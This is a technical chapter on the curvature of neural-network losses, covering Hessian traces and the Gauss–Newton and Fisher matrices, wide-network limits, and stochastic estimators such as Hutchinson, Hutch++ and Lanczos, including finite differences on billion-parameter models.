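A two-class network can output a logit z, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability p of class 1. The gradient of the log-probability of the label y is then (y − pᵢ)gᵢ. If y is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, (y − pᵢ)² averages pᵢ(1−pᵢ). This equals ℓᵢ″ for the cross-entropy loss, so F = G. For half the squared error, which corresponds to a normal distribution around the output with variance 1, the average of (y − fᵢ)² and ℓᵢ″ are both 1, so F = G again.

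More generally, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) shows that F equals G if the loss is a negative log-probability and the network outputs the natural parameters of an exponential family, such as the normal distribution with fixed variance or the softmax classifier. In these cases, the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs don't depend on the label. If a network outputs both the mean and the log-variance of a normal distribution, these derivatives do depend on the label, and F and G differ.

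The "empirical Fisher" is similar to F but uses the actual training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, warn that it is not in general an estimate of F and need not contain useful curvature information. For squared error it is (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²gᵢgᵢᵀ, which is zero at a perfect fit, where G equals H. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for F itself, so a trace reported under that name may be the trace of either matrix.

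### Gradient lengths and similarities

With half the squared error as the loss, ℓᵢ″ is 1 and G is the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ. The trace of gᵢgᵢᵀ is |gᵢ|², and the trace of gᵢgᵢᵀgⱼgⱼᵀ is (gᵢ·gⱼ)². Hence

Tr(G) = (1/N) Σᵢ |gᵢ|² and Tr(G²) = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ (gᵢ·gⱼ)².

Tr(G) is the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the N examples, so gradients are enough to estimate it. Tr(G²) is the squared inner product of two examples' gradients, averaged over all N² pairs, including each example paired with itself. Neither formula contains the labels, which affect G only through the weights that training reaches.

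Suppose that all N gradients have the same squared length c. Then Tr(G) = c whatever their directions. If they are all perpendicular, only the N pairs of an example with itself contribute to Tr(G²), which is c²/N, and the participation ratio of G is N. If the gradients are identical, every pair contributes c², and the ratio is 1. If every two different gradients have the same cosine ρ between them, the ratio is

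N / (1 + (N−1)ρ²).

One eigenvalue is then c(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N, and N−1 others are c(1−ρ)/N. The table gives the values for a thousand examples.

| Cosine ρ between gradients | Participation ratio of G | Largest eigenvalue as a share of Tr(G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Even slight similarity between examples matters, because almost a million pairs consist of different examples and only a thousand pair an example with itself. At ρ = 0.1, the participation ratio of 91 does not show that one eigenvalue is 112 times as large as each of the other 999.

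G is a sum of N matrices of rank one, so at most N of its eigenvalues are nonzero. A network with more weights than examples therefore has a degenerate Hessian wherever S vanishes, which explains many of the degenerate minima of section 1. But Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that trained networks still have a great many eigenvalues near zero when the examples far outnumber the weights, a case where the rank argument doesn't limit the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

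### What the remaining errors add

For squared error, ℓᵢ′ is the error eᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ. If the network fits every training example exactly, each term of S is multiplied by zero, so H = G. Near an exact fit, S is small because none of its eigenvalues can exceed, in absolute value, the average |eᵢ| times the largest curvature of any fᵢ. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, note that S also vanishes without an exact fit if the labels are the network's own outputs plus noise with mean zero, because the errors then average out. With finitely many examples, they average out only approximately.

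Away from these cases, S can affect the two traces very differently:

Tr(H) = Tr(G) + Tr(S),

Tr(H²) = Tr(G²) + 2Tr(GS) + Tr(S²).

Tr(S) contains only the pure second derivatives ∂²fᵢ/∂θₐ². In an ordinary layered network with linear or ReLU activations, the output is linear or piecewise linear in any single weight when the others are fixed, so these derivatives are zero away from the kinks. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) give Tr(S) = 0 for linear and ReLU networks in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*. Tr(H) then equals Tr(G) however large the errors are. The mixed derivatives between weights in different layers still contribute to Tr(S²), as they did at the saddle in section 1.

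Smooth activations give S a nonzero diagonal. In the one-hidden-layer classifier of Omae and colleagues, the maximum size of the diagonal entries depends on the largest value of |f″|, where f is the activation function. This value is 0.096 for the sigmoid, 0.25 for softplus, 0.77 for tanh and 0.80 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

In ReLU networks, a Hessian computed by automatic differentiation can also miss part of the curvature of the expected loss, even with unlimited data. Arjevani gives the example of the function max(x − w, 0), where x is a standard normal input and w is a weight. For almost every x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero, so averaging the values from automatic differentiation gives zero. But the average of the function over all x is smooth in w, and its second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40. This curvature comes from the kinks, which lie at different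 values of w for different inputs.

### Confident classifiers have small traces

For two-class cross-entropy, ℓᵢ″ = pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so

Tr(G) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)|gᵢ|²,

Tr(G²) = (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)pⱼ(1−pⱼ)(gᵢ·gⱼ)².

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the logit. The factor in S is ℓᵢ′ = pᵢ − qᵢ, where qᵢ is the correct label, 0 or 1. The two factors behave alike for correct predictions but not for wrong ones:

| Probability given to the correct class | Factor p(1−p) in G | Size of the factor p − q in S |
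|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the final layer's weights and bias by k > 1 multiplies every logit by k without changing its sign, so the network makes the same decisions with more confidence. The squared gradients grow by at most k², while p(1−p) eventually falls about as fast as e^(−k|z|). For an example with z = 2, raising k from 1 to 5 lowers p(1−p) from 0.105 to 0.000045. Even if its squared gradient grows 25-fold, its contribution to Tr(G) falls to about 1% of what it was. Unless some logit is exactly zero, Tr(G) and Tr(G²) both go to zero as k increases, and Tr(G²) falls faster because each of its terms contains two factors of the form p(1−p).

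The traces can rise before they fall as the logits grow. At z = 0.5, doubling the logit lowers p(1−p) only from 0.235 to 0.197, so if the squared gradient quadruples, the contribution more than triples. A small trace after training may reflect only the network's confidence, and does not by itself show whether its decisions are good.

With more than two classes, p becomes the vector of softmax probabilities, and the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces p(1−p). Its trace is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For ten classes, this is 0.9 when the network assigns them equal probability and 0 when it assigns probability 1 to a single class.

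Under cross-entropy, S isn't necessarily negligible compared with G when the network fits the data. For a correct prediction, the factor in S is between one and two times the factor in G. For confident mistakes, the factor in G approaches 0 and the factor in S approaches 1, so S can dominate. Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024) observed this in untrained networks in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*. They multiplied all initial weights of a fully connected and a convolutional network by a factor α and measured Tr(H)/√Tr(H²), whose square is the participation ratio. To make this feasible, they restricted the Hessian to random 50-dimensional subspaces.

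When α was large, the softmax probabilities collapsed to 0 and 1 and G almost vanished. That left mostly S, whose positive and negative eigenvalues largely cancel, so the measured ratio fell to near zero. The ratio also fell to near zero when α was very small, because G shrinks faster than S as α decreases. In a ReLU network with n layers and no biases, multiplying the weights by α multiplies the outputs by αⁿ, so at fixed probabilities G is proportional to α^(2n−2) and S to α^(n−2).

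Vysogorets and colleagues also showed how to separate the scale of the weights from confidence. Dividing the logits by αⁿ restores the original probabilities, and the Hessian becomes H/α². Tr(H) is therefore divided by α² and Tr(H²) by α⁴, while the participation ratio stays the same.

### Wide networks with random weights

The formulas for G are much simpler in a wide, untrained network because each gradient's length and each inner product is a sum over many random units. Karakida and colleagues calculated the eigenvalue statistics of F for these networks with squared error. They assumed fully connected layers with widths proportional to a large number M, independent Gaussian weights with variance proportional to 1/M, and independent standard Gaussian inputs.

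In this limit, every example's gradient has nearly the same squared length c, and every two different examples have nearly the same cosine ρ between their gradients. Both can be computed layer by layer from the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases. For one output, the results of Karakida and colleagues are therefore those of the equal-cosine example above:

Tr(G) = c,

Tr(G²) = c²(1 + (N−1)ρ²)/N,

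λmax = c(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N.

The squared length c grows in proportion to M, and the number of weights D grows as M². The mean eigenvalue therefore shrinks as 1/M, the variance of the eigenvalues approaches a constant, and λmax grows as M. With C outputs, both traces are C times as large and λmax stays the same. The participation ratio is C·N/(1 + (N−1)ρ²), or about C/ρ² for large N, so it doesn't depend on the network's width or number of weights.

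G has no negative eigenvalues, so at most Tr(G)/k of its eigenvalues can be k or larger. This means that even with unlimited data, only about M of the roughly M² eigenvalues can exceed any fixed size.

Karakida and colleagues checked the mean, mean square and maximum on tanh, ReLU and linear networks, using 100 Gaussian inputs and 100 random draws of the weights. All three agreed very well with the theory at large widths. The calculation treats the weights in the backward pass, which computes gradients, as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. It also leaves out networks that have an odd activation such as tanh and no biases, for which ρ is zero at leading order.

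### Wide networks during training

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*, drop the independence assumption and include S. They fix the number of examples and let the layers of a fully connected network with a smooth activation become infinitely wide, one after another. The inner products gᵢ·gⱼ, which make up the "neural tangent kernel" Θ, then converge to values that do not depend on the random initial weights and stay constant during training.

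Their main theorem is that for every k ≥ 1, Tr(Hᵏ) approaches Tr(Gᵏ) + Tr(Sᵏ). For k = 1 this is true of any two matrices. For k = 2 it means that the cross term 2Tr(GS) disappears. The reason is that the product GS shrinks to zero, so S has almost no curvature in the directions where G has a lot, and vice versa. For a network with one output and squared error, the limits are:

| Quantity | Limit | During training |
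|---|---|---|
| Tr(G) | (1/N) Σᵢ Θᵢᵢ | Constant |
| Tr(G²) | (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ² | Constant |
| Tr(S) | (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢeᵢ | Goes to zero with the errors |
| Tr(S²) | (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ eᵢΥᵢⱼeⱼ | Goes to zero with the errors |
| Tr(Sᵏ), k ≥ 3 | 0 | Zero throughout |

Here uᵢ is the sum of the pure second derivatives of fᵢ, and Υᵢⱼ is the sum, over all pairs of weights, of the products of the corresponding second derivatives of fᵢ and fⱼ. Jacot and colleagues prove that the kernel Υ stays constant during training, while Tr(S²) falls as the errors eᵢ shrink. In their introduction, however, they write that Tr(S²) stays constant.

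As the network gets wider, the curvature in S spreads over more directions, so Tr(S²) can stay finite while the higher moments vanish. If S had m eigenvalues of size 1/√m, half of them negative, their squares would add up to 1 for any m, but their fourth powers would add up to only 1/m. With m equal to a million, each eigenvalue would have size 0.001. In a very wide network at the start of training, part of Tr(H²) comes from many tiny curvatures like these, which have no visible effect on λmax. Tr(S) would be zero in this example, but in a network its average at initialization is positive for a smoothed ReLU and can be negative for the arctangent.

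To test the theory, Jacot and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units each, squared error, and 256 MNIST images of handwritten digits, scaled down to 14 by 14 pixels. The traces of H, H², H³ and H⁴, averaged over 250 trials, closely matched the predictions during training. S affected only Tr(H) and Tr(H²), and only early on.

Dyer and Gur-Ari reach the same conclusion about the second moment by another method, in which all layers widen together. Their method rests on a conjecture that they prove for linear networks and some nonlinear ones. In their ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on 100 images from each of two MNIST classes, the traces of H, H³ and H⁴ were close to the values predicted from the kernel from the start. Tr(H²) differed substantially from its predicted value at initialization but agreed with it after training. We would expect this if S adds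 to Tr(H²) but not to Tr(H).

Under cross-entropy, the traces of G change during training even if Θ doesn't, because the factors p(1−p) change with the predictions. (The formula that Jacot and colleagues print for this factor has a maximum of ⅓ instead of ¼, which is a misprint.)

The absolute sizes of the traces also depend on how the weights are scaled. Karakida and colleagues find that Tr(G) grows in proportion to M, but it stays finite in the setup of Jacot and colleagues, who give each weight a variance of 1 and multiply it by 1/√M inside the network. The functions are the same, but each derivative is smaller by a factor of √M, which makes Tr(G) smaller by a factor of M and Tr(G²) by a factor of M². The participation ratio of G doesn't change. Comparing traces between networks of different widths is therefore meaningful only if both use the same convention.

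### Networks that learn features

A constant kernel means that training hardly changes the network's features, the patterns that its hidden units respond to. Training only recombines the features of the random initial network. To get a limit in which features do change, Jacot and colleagues divide the output of a network of width M by √M and multiply the learning rate by M. This "mean-field" scaling turns the Hessian into G/M + S/√M, and multiplying that by M to account for the higher learning rate gives G + √M·S.

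S now dominates at initialization. The rescaled Tr(H) is random, with mean zero and a typical size proportional to √M, and the rescaled Tr(H²) is proportional to M. Their participation ratio therefore does not systematically grow or shrink with width. These results assume that the main theorem still holds when all layers widen together, and they describe only the first two moments at initialization. Jacot and colleagues say the behavior becomes much more complex during training.

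The split H = G + S and the per-example formulas remain exact in a network that learns features. But the gradients gᵢ change direction and length during training, so their initial inner products no longer determine the later traces of G. The trained weights also depend on the data, so we can't average over them as if they were independent random numbers. Assuming a fixed number of examples and unlimited width is also a poor approximation for a network trained on a data set as large as the network.

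Several papers from 2025 and 2026 relax some of these assumptions. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves, for deep linear networks under certain conditions on the initial weights and data, that the largest absolute eigenvalue of S decays exponentially during training. This result doesn't require the weights to stay close to their initial values, so S can vanish even if the kernel changes. However, linear networks can represent only linear functions, and the proof relies on the loss converging to its minimum.

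*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) shows that, for data drawn from a mixture of high-dimensional distributions, a few summary statistics of the weights determine the spectrum of each diagonal block of the Hessian at any point in parameter space. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the Hessian during gradient descent. The bulk of its eigenvalues follows a generalized Marchenko–Pastur law, a distribution known from random covariance matrices, even though the weights come to depend on the training data. Beyond this bulk, learning affects the spectrum only by producing outliers.

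*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) calculates the Hessian's spectrum at typical trained solutions for a small class of two-layer networks that learn from the outputs of a teacher network of the same kind. A few macroscopic quantities determine the bulk of the spectrum, which the paper compares with simulations of gradient descent. The limiting distribution leaves out a fixed number of outliers whose eigenvectors align closely with the teacher's weights. If these outliers stay bounded as the network grows, their share of both traces goes to zero, so the traces could fail to reflect the directions that the network has learned.

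## How are the traces measured in large networks?

Researchers estimate both traces of a large network's Hessian, H, by multiplying H by random vectors and averaging two simple functions of the results. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one or two gradients and doesn't require computing H itself. The random error in the estimate of Tr(H) depends on Tr(H²), so Tr(H) is hardest to measure when positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel, because Tr(H) is then small relative to the error. Several common shortcuts keep the estimate of Tr(H) correct on average but bias the estimate of Tr(H²).

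### Hessian-vector products

If we move the weights a small distance r along a vector v, the gradient changes by approximately rHv. The Hessian-vector product Hv is therefore the rate at which the gradient changes along v. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed that we can compute Hv exactly by differentiating every step of the gradient calculation with respect to r and setting r to zero. This takes about as much computation as computing the gradient.

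We get the same result by differentiating the single number g·v with respect to the weights, where g is the gradient of the loss and v is held fixed. In the two-weight network of section 1, g·v is (ab − 1)(bv₁ + av₂). Its derivative with respect to a is b²v₁ + (2ab − 1)v₂, which is the first entry of Hv.

The compute needed for a Hessian-vector product depends on the implementation. In *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick*, a discussion on the PyTorch forum, one participant counts it in units of C, the compute for one forward pass. By that count, a gradient takes 2C, and a Hessian-vector product takes 3C if the implementation combines forward and backward differentiation or 4C if it differentiates backward twice.

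A third method uses only ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv))/(2ε).

This costs two gradients and is easy to run on models spread over many processors, but the result depends on the step size ε.

### Hutchinson's estimator

Hutchinson's method turns these products into estimates of the traces:

1. Draw a random vector v whose D entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1.
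2. Compute Hv.
3. Record v·Hv and the squared length |Hv|².
4. Repeat K times. The average of v·Hv estimates Tr(H), and the average of |Hv|² estimates Tr(H²).

The method works for the same reason as the noise formulas in section 1, with v in place of the noise. One product per draw is enough to estimate both traces. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies this method to a different curvature matrix, which describes how a language model's output responds to changes in its internal activations.

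The entries of v are usually either standard Gaussian samples or random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the saddle of the two-weight network, Tr(H) = 0 and Tr(H²) = 2. With random signs, v·Hv = −2v₁v₂ is either 2 or −2 in each draw and approaches 0 only when averaged over many draws, while |Hv|² is exactly 2 every time.

### How many draws are enough?

For Gaussian vectors, the variance follows from section 1, where the change in loss, ½εᵀHε, had variance s⁴Tr(H²)/2. Setting s = 1 and dropping the factor ½ gives v·Hv a variance of 2Tr(H²). The standard error after K draws is

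√(2Tr(H²)/K).

In the ten-outlier example of section 1, Tr(H²) is 100,000, so a hundred draws give an error of about 45. That is small beside the example's trace of 1,000, but it would be useless if large negative eigenvalues brought the trace down to 10 with the same Tr(H²). Dividing the error by the trace gives √(2/(Kr)), where r is the participation ratio:

| Tr(H), with Tr(H²) = 100,000 | Participation ratio | Relative error with 100 draws | Draws needed for a 10% error |
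|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5% | 20 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 45% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 447% | 200,000 |

Tr(H²) doesn't have this problem, because H² has no negative eigenvalues to cancel the positive ones. The variance of |Hv|² is 2Tr(H⁴), which is at most 2(Tr H²)². With K draws, the relative standard error of the Tr(H²) estimate is therefore at most √(2/K), or 14% for a hundred draws. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, recommend adding this estimate wherever the trace is close to zero but the Frobenius norm is not.

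Combining the two estimates into a participation ratio introduces a bias. The square of a noisy trace estimate averages (Tr H)² plus the variance of the estimate, so with K draws the ratio is too high by about 2/K. With ten draws, a true ratio of 0.9 would come out at about 1.1 on average, which would hide the saddle that a ratio below 1 proves. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), which studies second derivatives with respect to training labels instead of weights, avoids the bias in a squared trace by multiplying two independent estimates.

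Random signs give a smaller variance than Gaussian vectors. Because vᵢ² is always 1, the diagonal of H contributes exactly Tr(H) to every draw, and the error is twice the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over pairs with i < j. The products vᵢvⱼ for different pairs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the variance per draw is

2(Tr(H²) − Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ²).

How much this helps depends on the eigenvectors. If each of the ten outlier directions lined up with a single weight, H would be diagonal and one draw would give the exact trace. If the outliers were spread evenly over all million weights, every diagonal entry would be 0.001 and their squares would sum to only 1, so the variance would fall by one part in 100,000.

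The number of draws varies a lot in practice. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses a hundred random-sign vectors. *Layers Matter* (2026) recommends the trace as a measure of a layer's sensitivity because it needs only one Hessian-vector product per layer, compared with 10 to 20 for the layer's largest eigenvalue. But a single Gaussian draw has a relative error of 45% even at a participation ratio of 10, so comparing layers this way is reliable only if their traces differ by large factors.

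### Hutch++ and XTrace

The error of Hutchinson's method falls as 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many products. Hutch++ reduces the error by treating the outliers separately. It first multiplies H by k random vectors. H stretches vectors most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the k results span a subspace that contains most of the outlier directions. Hutch++ then uses k more products to compute this subspace's share of the trace without sampling error, and uses the last k for Hutchinson's estimator on the remainder.

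When the other eigenvalues in the ten-outlier example are ±0.001, plain Hutchinson with 99 Gaussian draws has an error of about 45. Hutch++, also using 99 Hessian-vector products, has an error of about 0.3, because the squares of those other eigenvalues sum to only about 1. Hutch++ could therefore measure a trace of 10 to within a few percent if a few outliers account for nearly all of Tr(H²).

A simple bound shows why capturing the largest eigenvalues helps. Let A be the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, and suppose that the subspace captures the k eigenvalues of largest absolute value. Each remaining eigenvalue has absolute value at most A/k, so their squares sum to at most A²/k. With k Gaussian draws, the sum of the remaining eigenvalues can then be estimated with a standard error of at most √2·A/k, which falls as 1/k instead of 1/√k. *Stochastic Trace Estimation for Parameter-Dependent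 Matrices Applied to Spectral Density Approximation* (Matti, He and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the known guarantees: a relative error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² matrix-vector products with Hutchinson's method and 1/ε with Hutch++ or the related Nyström++. The stronger guarantee requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues, for which A equals the trace. Near a saddle, the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, so A can be much larger than the trace and the relative error can be large.

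XTrace uses each random vector both to build the subspace and to test the remainder. It leaves out each of the n vectors in turn, builds the subspace from the other n − 1, tests the remainder with the one left out, and averages the n estimates. *StAD* (2026), a paper on generative models, counts 3n matrix-vector products for Hutch++ and 2n for this newer type of estimator, which it describes as having much smaller errors for the same number of products.

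Both methods have to store the subspace, whereas Hutchinson's method can discard each vector after use. For a billion weights, 33 vectors of 32-bit numbers take 132 gigabytes. One way to use less memory is to work with the neural tangent kernel from section 3, whose vectors have one entry per training example instead of one per weight. *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation* uses Hutch++ to estimate the kernel's trace and Frobenius norm. For squared error, the kernel divided by the number of examples has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G, so these two numbers also give Tr(G) and Tr(G²), though not the traces of H.

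### Recovering an approximate spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same Hessian-vector products to approximate the whole distribution of eigenvalues. It starts from a random unit vector q₁, computes Hq₁, subtracts the part that lies along q₁, and rescales the rest to unit length to get q₂. Each later step multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the parts along all the vectors so far, and rescales again. After m steps, the values qₖ·Hqₖ and the lengths before rescaling form a small m by m matrix T.

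The eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, usually converging first to the outliers at either end. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of T estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues near the corresponding eigenvalue of T. Averaging over several starting vectors gives an approximate density of H's eigenvalues.

This can show what share of the eigenvalues are negative, which the two traces cannot. The ten-outlier example with tiny eigenvalues has only three distinct eigenvalues: 100, 0.001 and −0.001. In exact arithmetic, three steps would find all three and show that about half of the eigenvalues are negative. However, errors much larger than 0.001 would make the tiny positive and negative eigenvalues indistinguishable.

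The extra steps don't improve the trace estimates. For a given starting vector q₁, the method estimates Tr(H) as D times q₁·Hq₁ and Tr(H²) as D times |Hq₁|², so both estimates are already determined by the first Hessian-vector product, Hq₁. Only more starting vectors reduce their error.

Matti and colleagues estimate a smoothed density by replacing each eigenvalue with a narrow bump. The height of the density at a point t is the trace of a function of H that is nonnegative even if H has negative eigenvalues, so the stronger guarantee for Nyström++ applies. The method can also reuse the same random vectors for every t.

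### Mini-batches and weight decay

Researchers often estimate Hv from a mini-batch, a random sample of the training examples. Let H_B be the Hessian of the loss on the batch. The average of H_B over batches is H, so v·H_Bv still averages to Tr(H). But |H_Bv|² averages to Tr(H²) plus the average squared Frobenius norm of H_B − H, so on average it overestimates Tr(H²).

The excess can be large. By the formula in Section 3, Tr(G²) is c²/91 for a thousand examples whose output gradients all have squared length c and a cosine of 0.1 with one another. For a batch of 100, the formula gives c²/50, which is 1.8 times too high. For a batch of 10, it gives c²/9, about ten times too high. Tr(G) is c in every case, so the participation ratio falls from 91 to 50 or 9 only because the batch is smaller.

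One way to remove the bias is to draw two batches A and B independently, multiply both Hessians by the same v, and use (H_Av)·(H_Bv) instead of the squared length. The errors of the two batches are independent, so this product equals Tr(H²) on average. Averaging Hv over the whole training set before squaring also works. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) warns against the similar mistake of applying each batch's Hessian twice and averaging the results to get H²v.

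A penalty on large weights can distort the trace. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh note that adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of H. With their λ of 0.0005 and a million weights, this would add 1,000 to Tr(H). In the ten-outlier example, the penalty would double the trace but raise Tr(H²) by only 3, so the participation ratio would rise from 10 to 40. Two measurements are therefore comparable only if both include the penalty or both leave it out.

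### Finite differences on models with billions of parameters

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the two-gradient formula for models too large for a single processor. Each processor holds one slice of the weights. It shifts that slice by the matching part of εv and takes part in an ordinary gradient calculation, then does the same with a shift of −εv from the original weights. No processor needs a full copy of the weights unless normal training already requires one.

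The formula has two competing errors. Higher derivatives of the loss contribute an error proportional to ε², while rounding errors in the gradients grow as 1/ε, because the formula divides a small difference by ε. For a vector v of length 1, Granziol and Juarev give these typical values at the best step size:

| Arithmetic | Relative rounding error | Best ε | Error in Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 0.00001 |
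| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.0039 | about 0.1 | about 0.01 |

An error of 0.01 could easily matter for the trace. In the ten-outlier example, v·Hv for a random v of length 1 averages only 0.001, the mean eigenvalue, so a systematic error of 0.01 along v would be ten times the average.

The experiments only partly support the recommended step sizes. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, clear outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001 but not at 0.00001 or 0.01. Only at 0.001 does the formula's range for 32-bit arithmetic overlap the range that worked. Storing the Lanczos vectors in 16 bits while keeping the scalar calculations in 32 bits changed the spectrum very little. Using 30 times as much data also had very little effect on it.

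One Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two gradients plus some minor vector operations, and the rest of the Lanczos step added less than 2% in two tests. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight processors, a product took 22 seconds with a new method and 90 seconds with an earlier program, even though the new method's batch was two and a half times as large. Estimating a spectrum from ten starting vectors, with a hundred steps each, would take a thousand products, or about six hours at 22 seconds per product.

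Their largest model is an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They ran ten Lanczos steps on 64-token text sequences and found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot only indicative because they don't know the model's training data. Rounding may also be a problem. They used ε = 0.0001, so a random v of length 1 shifts a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size would not change at all unless the program stored them more precisely. The error formula includes rounding in the gradients but not in the weights.

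### Activations with kinks

Automatic differentiation misses the curvature at the kinks of ReLU networks (Section 3). Finite differences include some of it, because a step from θ − εv to θ + εv crosses kinks. The two methods can therefore give different traces for the same network.

In *Curvature in the Looking-Glass*, Duersch, Catanach and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly kinks affect the gradient. They moved every weight of a ResNet-18 image classifier by λ or −λ at random and averaged the squared change in the gradient. If the Hessian alone determined the change, this average would be λ²Tr(H²), so doubling λ would quadruple it. The average grew more slowly than λ² in most of the network, but not in the final layer, which has no ReLUs after it.

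A simple model explains the difference. The chance of crossing a given kink is proportional to the step size, but the jump in the gradient has a fixed size. Dividing the average jump by the step size therefore gives a finite contribution to the trace. But for Tr(H²), we divide the average squared jump by the square of the step size, and the result grows without limit as the step shrinks. If the average squared change were instead proportional to the step size raised to the power 1.5, halving the step would raise the estimate of Tr(H²) by 41%. The estimate depends on the step size, so a finite-difference value of Tr(H²) for a ReLU network means little unless the researchers report the step size too.

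### Gradient norms instead of second derivatives

Many studies replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G or the Fisher matrix F, which require only first derivatives. As section 3 showed, this substitution doesn't change the trace that automatic differentiation computes for a layered ReLU network, but it can change the trace of the square, and it removes any negative curvature.

For a classifier or language model, an identity gives Tr(F) from gradient lengths alone. Let p_y be the probability that the network assigns to label y. Differentiating −log p_y twice gives

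−∇² log p_y = (∇ log p_y)(∇ log p_y)ᵀ − ∇²p_y/p_y.

Now draw y from the network's own probabilities. The last term averages Σ_y p_y(∇²p_y/p_y) = Σ_y ∇²p_y. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Only the first term remains, and its trace is a squared length:

Tr(F) = average of |∇ log p_y|².

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) use this identity in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* to measure how flat the loss is around fine-tuned language models. They take 16 held-out examples and four positions in each. At each position, they draw one token from the model's prediction, compute the gradient of its log-probability, and square the gradient's length. This takes 64 ordinary gradients and no Hessian-vector products. They found that adding this measure to validation loss did not reliably improve predictions of task quality.

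The identity gives Tr(H) if the model's predicted distribution matches the true distribution of the next token in almost every context. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise it gives Tr(F), which they treat as a proxy for flatness. Section 3 showed that F equals G for softmax outputs, so the average is Tr(G) however well the model fits, and it equals Tr(H) whenever Tr(S) is zero. Using the true token instead of one sampled from the model would give the trace of the empirical Fisher, which can be much smaller when the model is confident.

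Sixty-four samples may be too few when the model is confident. If a two-class prediction gives one class a probability of 0.99, and the logit has gradient g, a sampled label contributes 0.0001|g|² with probability 0.99 and 0.98|g|² with probability 0.01. The average is 0.0099|g|², and almost all of it comes from the unlikely label. If all 64 predictions were like this, there would be a 53% chance of drawing no unlikely labels, and the estimate would then be 1% of the true value.

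First derivatives can also give Tr(F²), because it is the average of (s·s′)² for two independently sampled gradients s and s′ of log p_y. Storing many full gradients takes a lot of memory, but Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show how to compress output gradients into short random sketches that preserve inner products on average. Squaring the inner product of two sketches would add a bias from their noise, so they make two independent sketches of every gradient and multiply the two resulting inner products, much as in the two-batch method above.

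### Traces of single layers

A common approximation keeps each layer's block of H and sets the entries that link different layers to zero. This doesn't change Tr(H), which depends only on the diagonal, but it can change Tr(H²) a great deal.

Granziol and Juarev tested the approximation on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each layer, they compared its part of Hv with the same part computed after setting v to zero outside that layer. The two would be equal if the approximation were exact. The average relative error was 0.94, and the average cosine between them was 0.31.

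If the Hessian-vector products are accurate and v is random, the squared relative error is roughly the share of the sum of the layer's squared Hessian entries that comes from entries linking it to other layers. An error of 0.94 means a share of about 88%, which would make the cosine about 0.34, close to the measured value. Computing the trace of the squared Hessian block for each layer and adding the results would therefore miss most of Tr(H²) and make the participation ratio roughly eight times too high.

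In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the relative error was 1.21 and the average cosine was almost exactly zero. Numerical noise may have dominated these products, since two unrelated vectors would produce both values, while links between layers alone should give an error of at most about 1. Granziol and Juarev instead take the result as evidence of even stronger links between layers.

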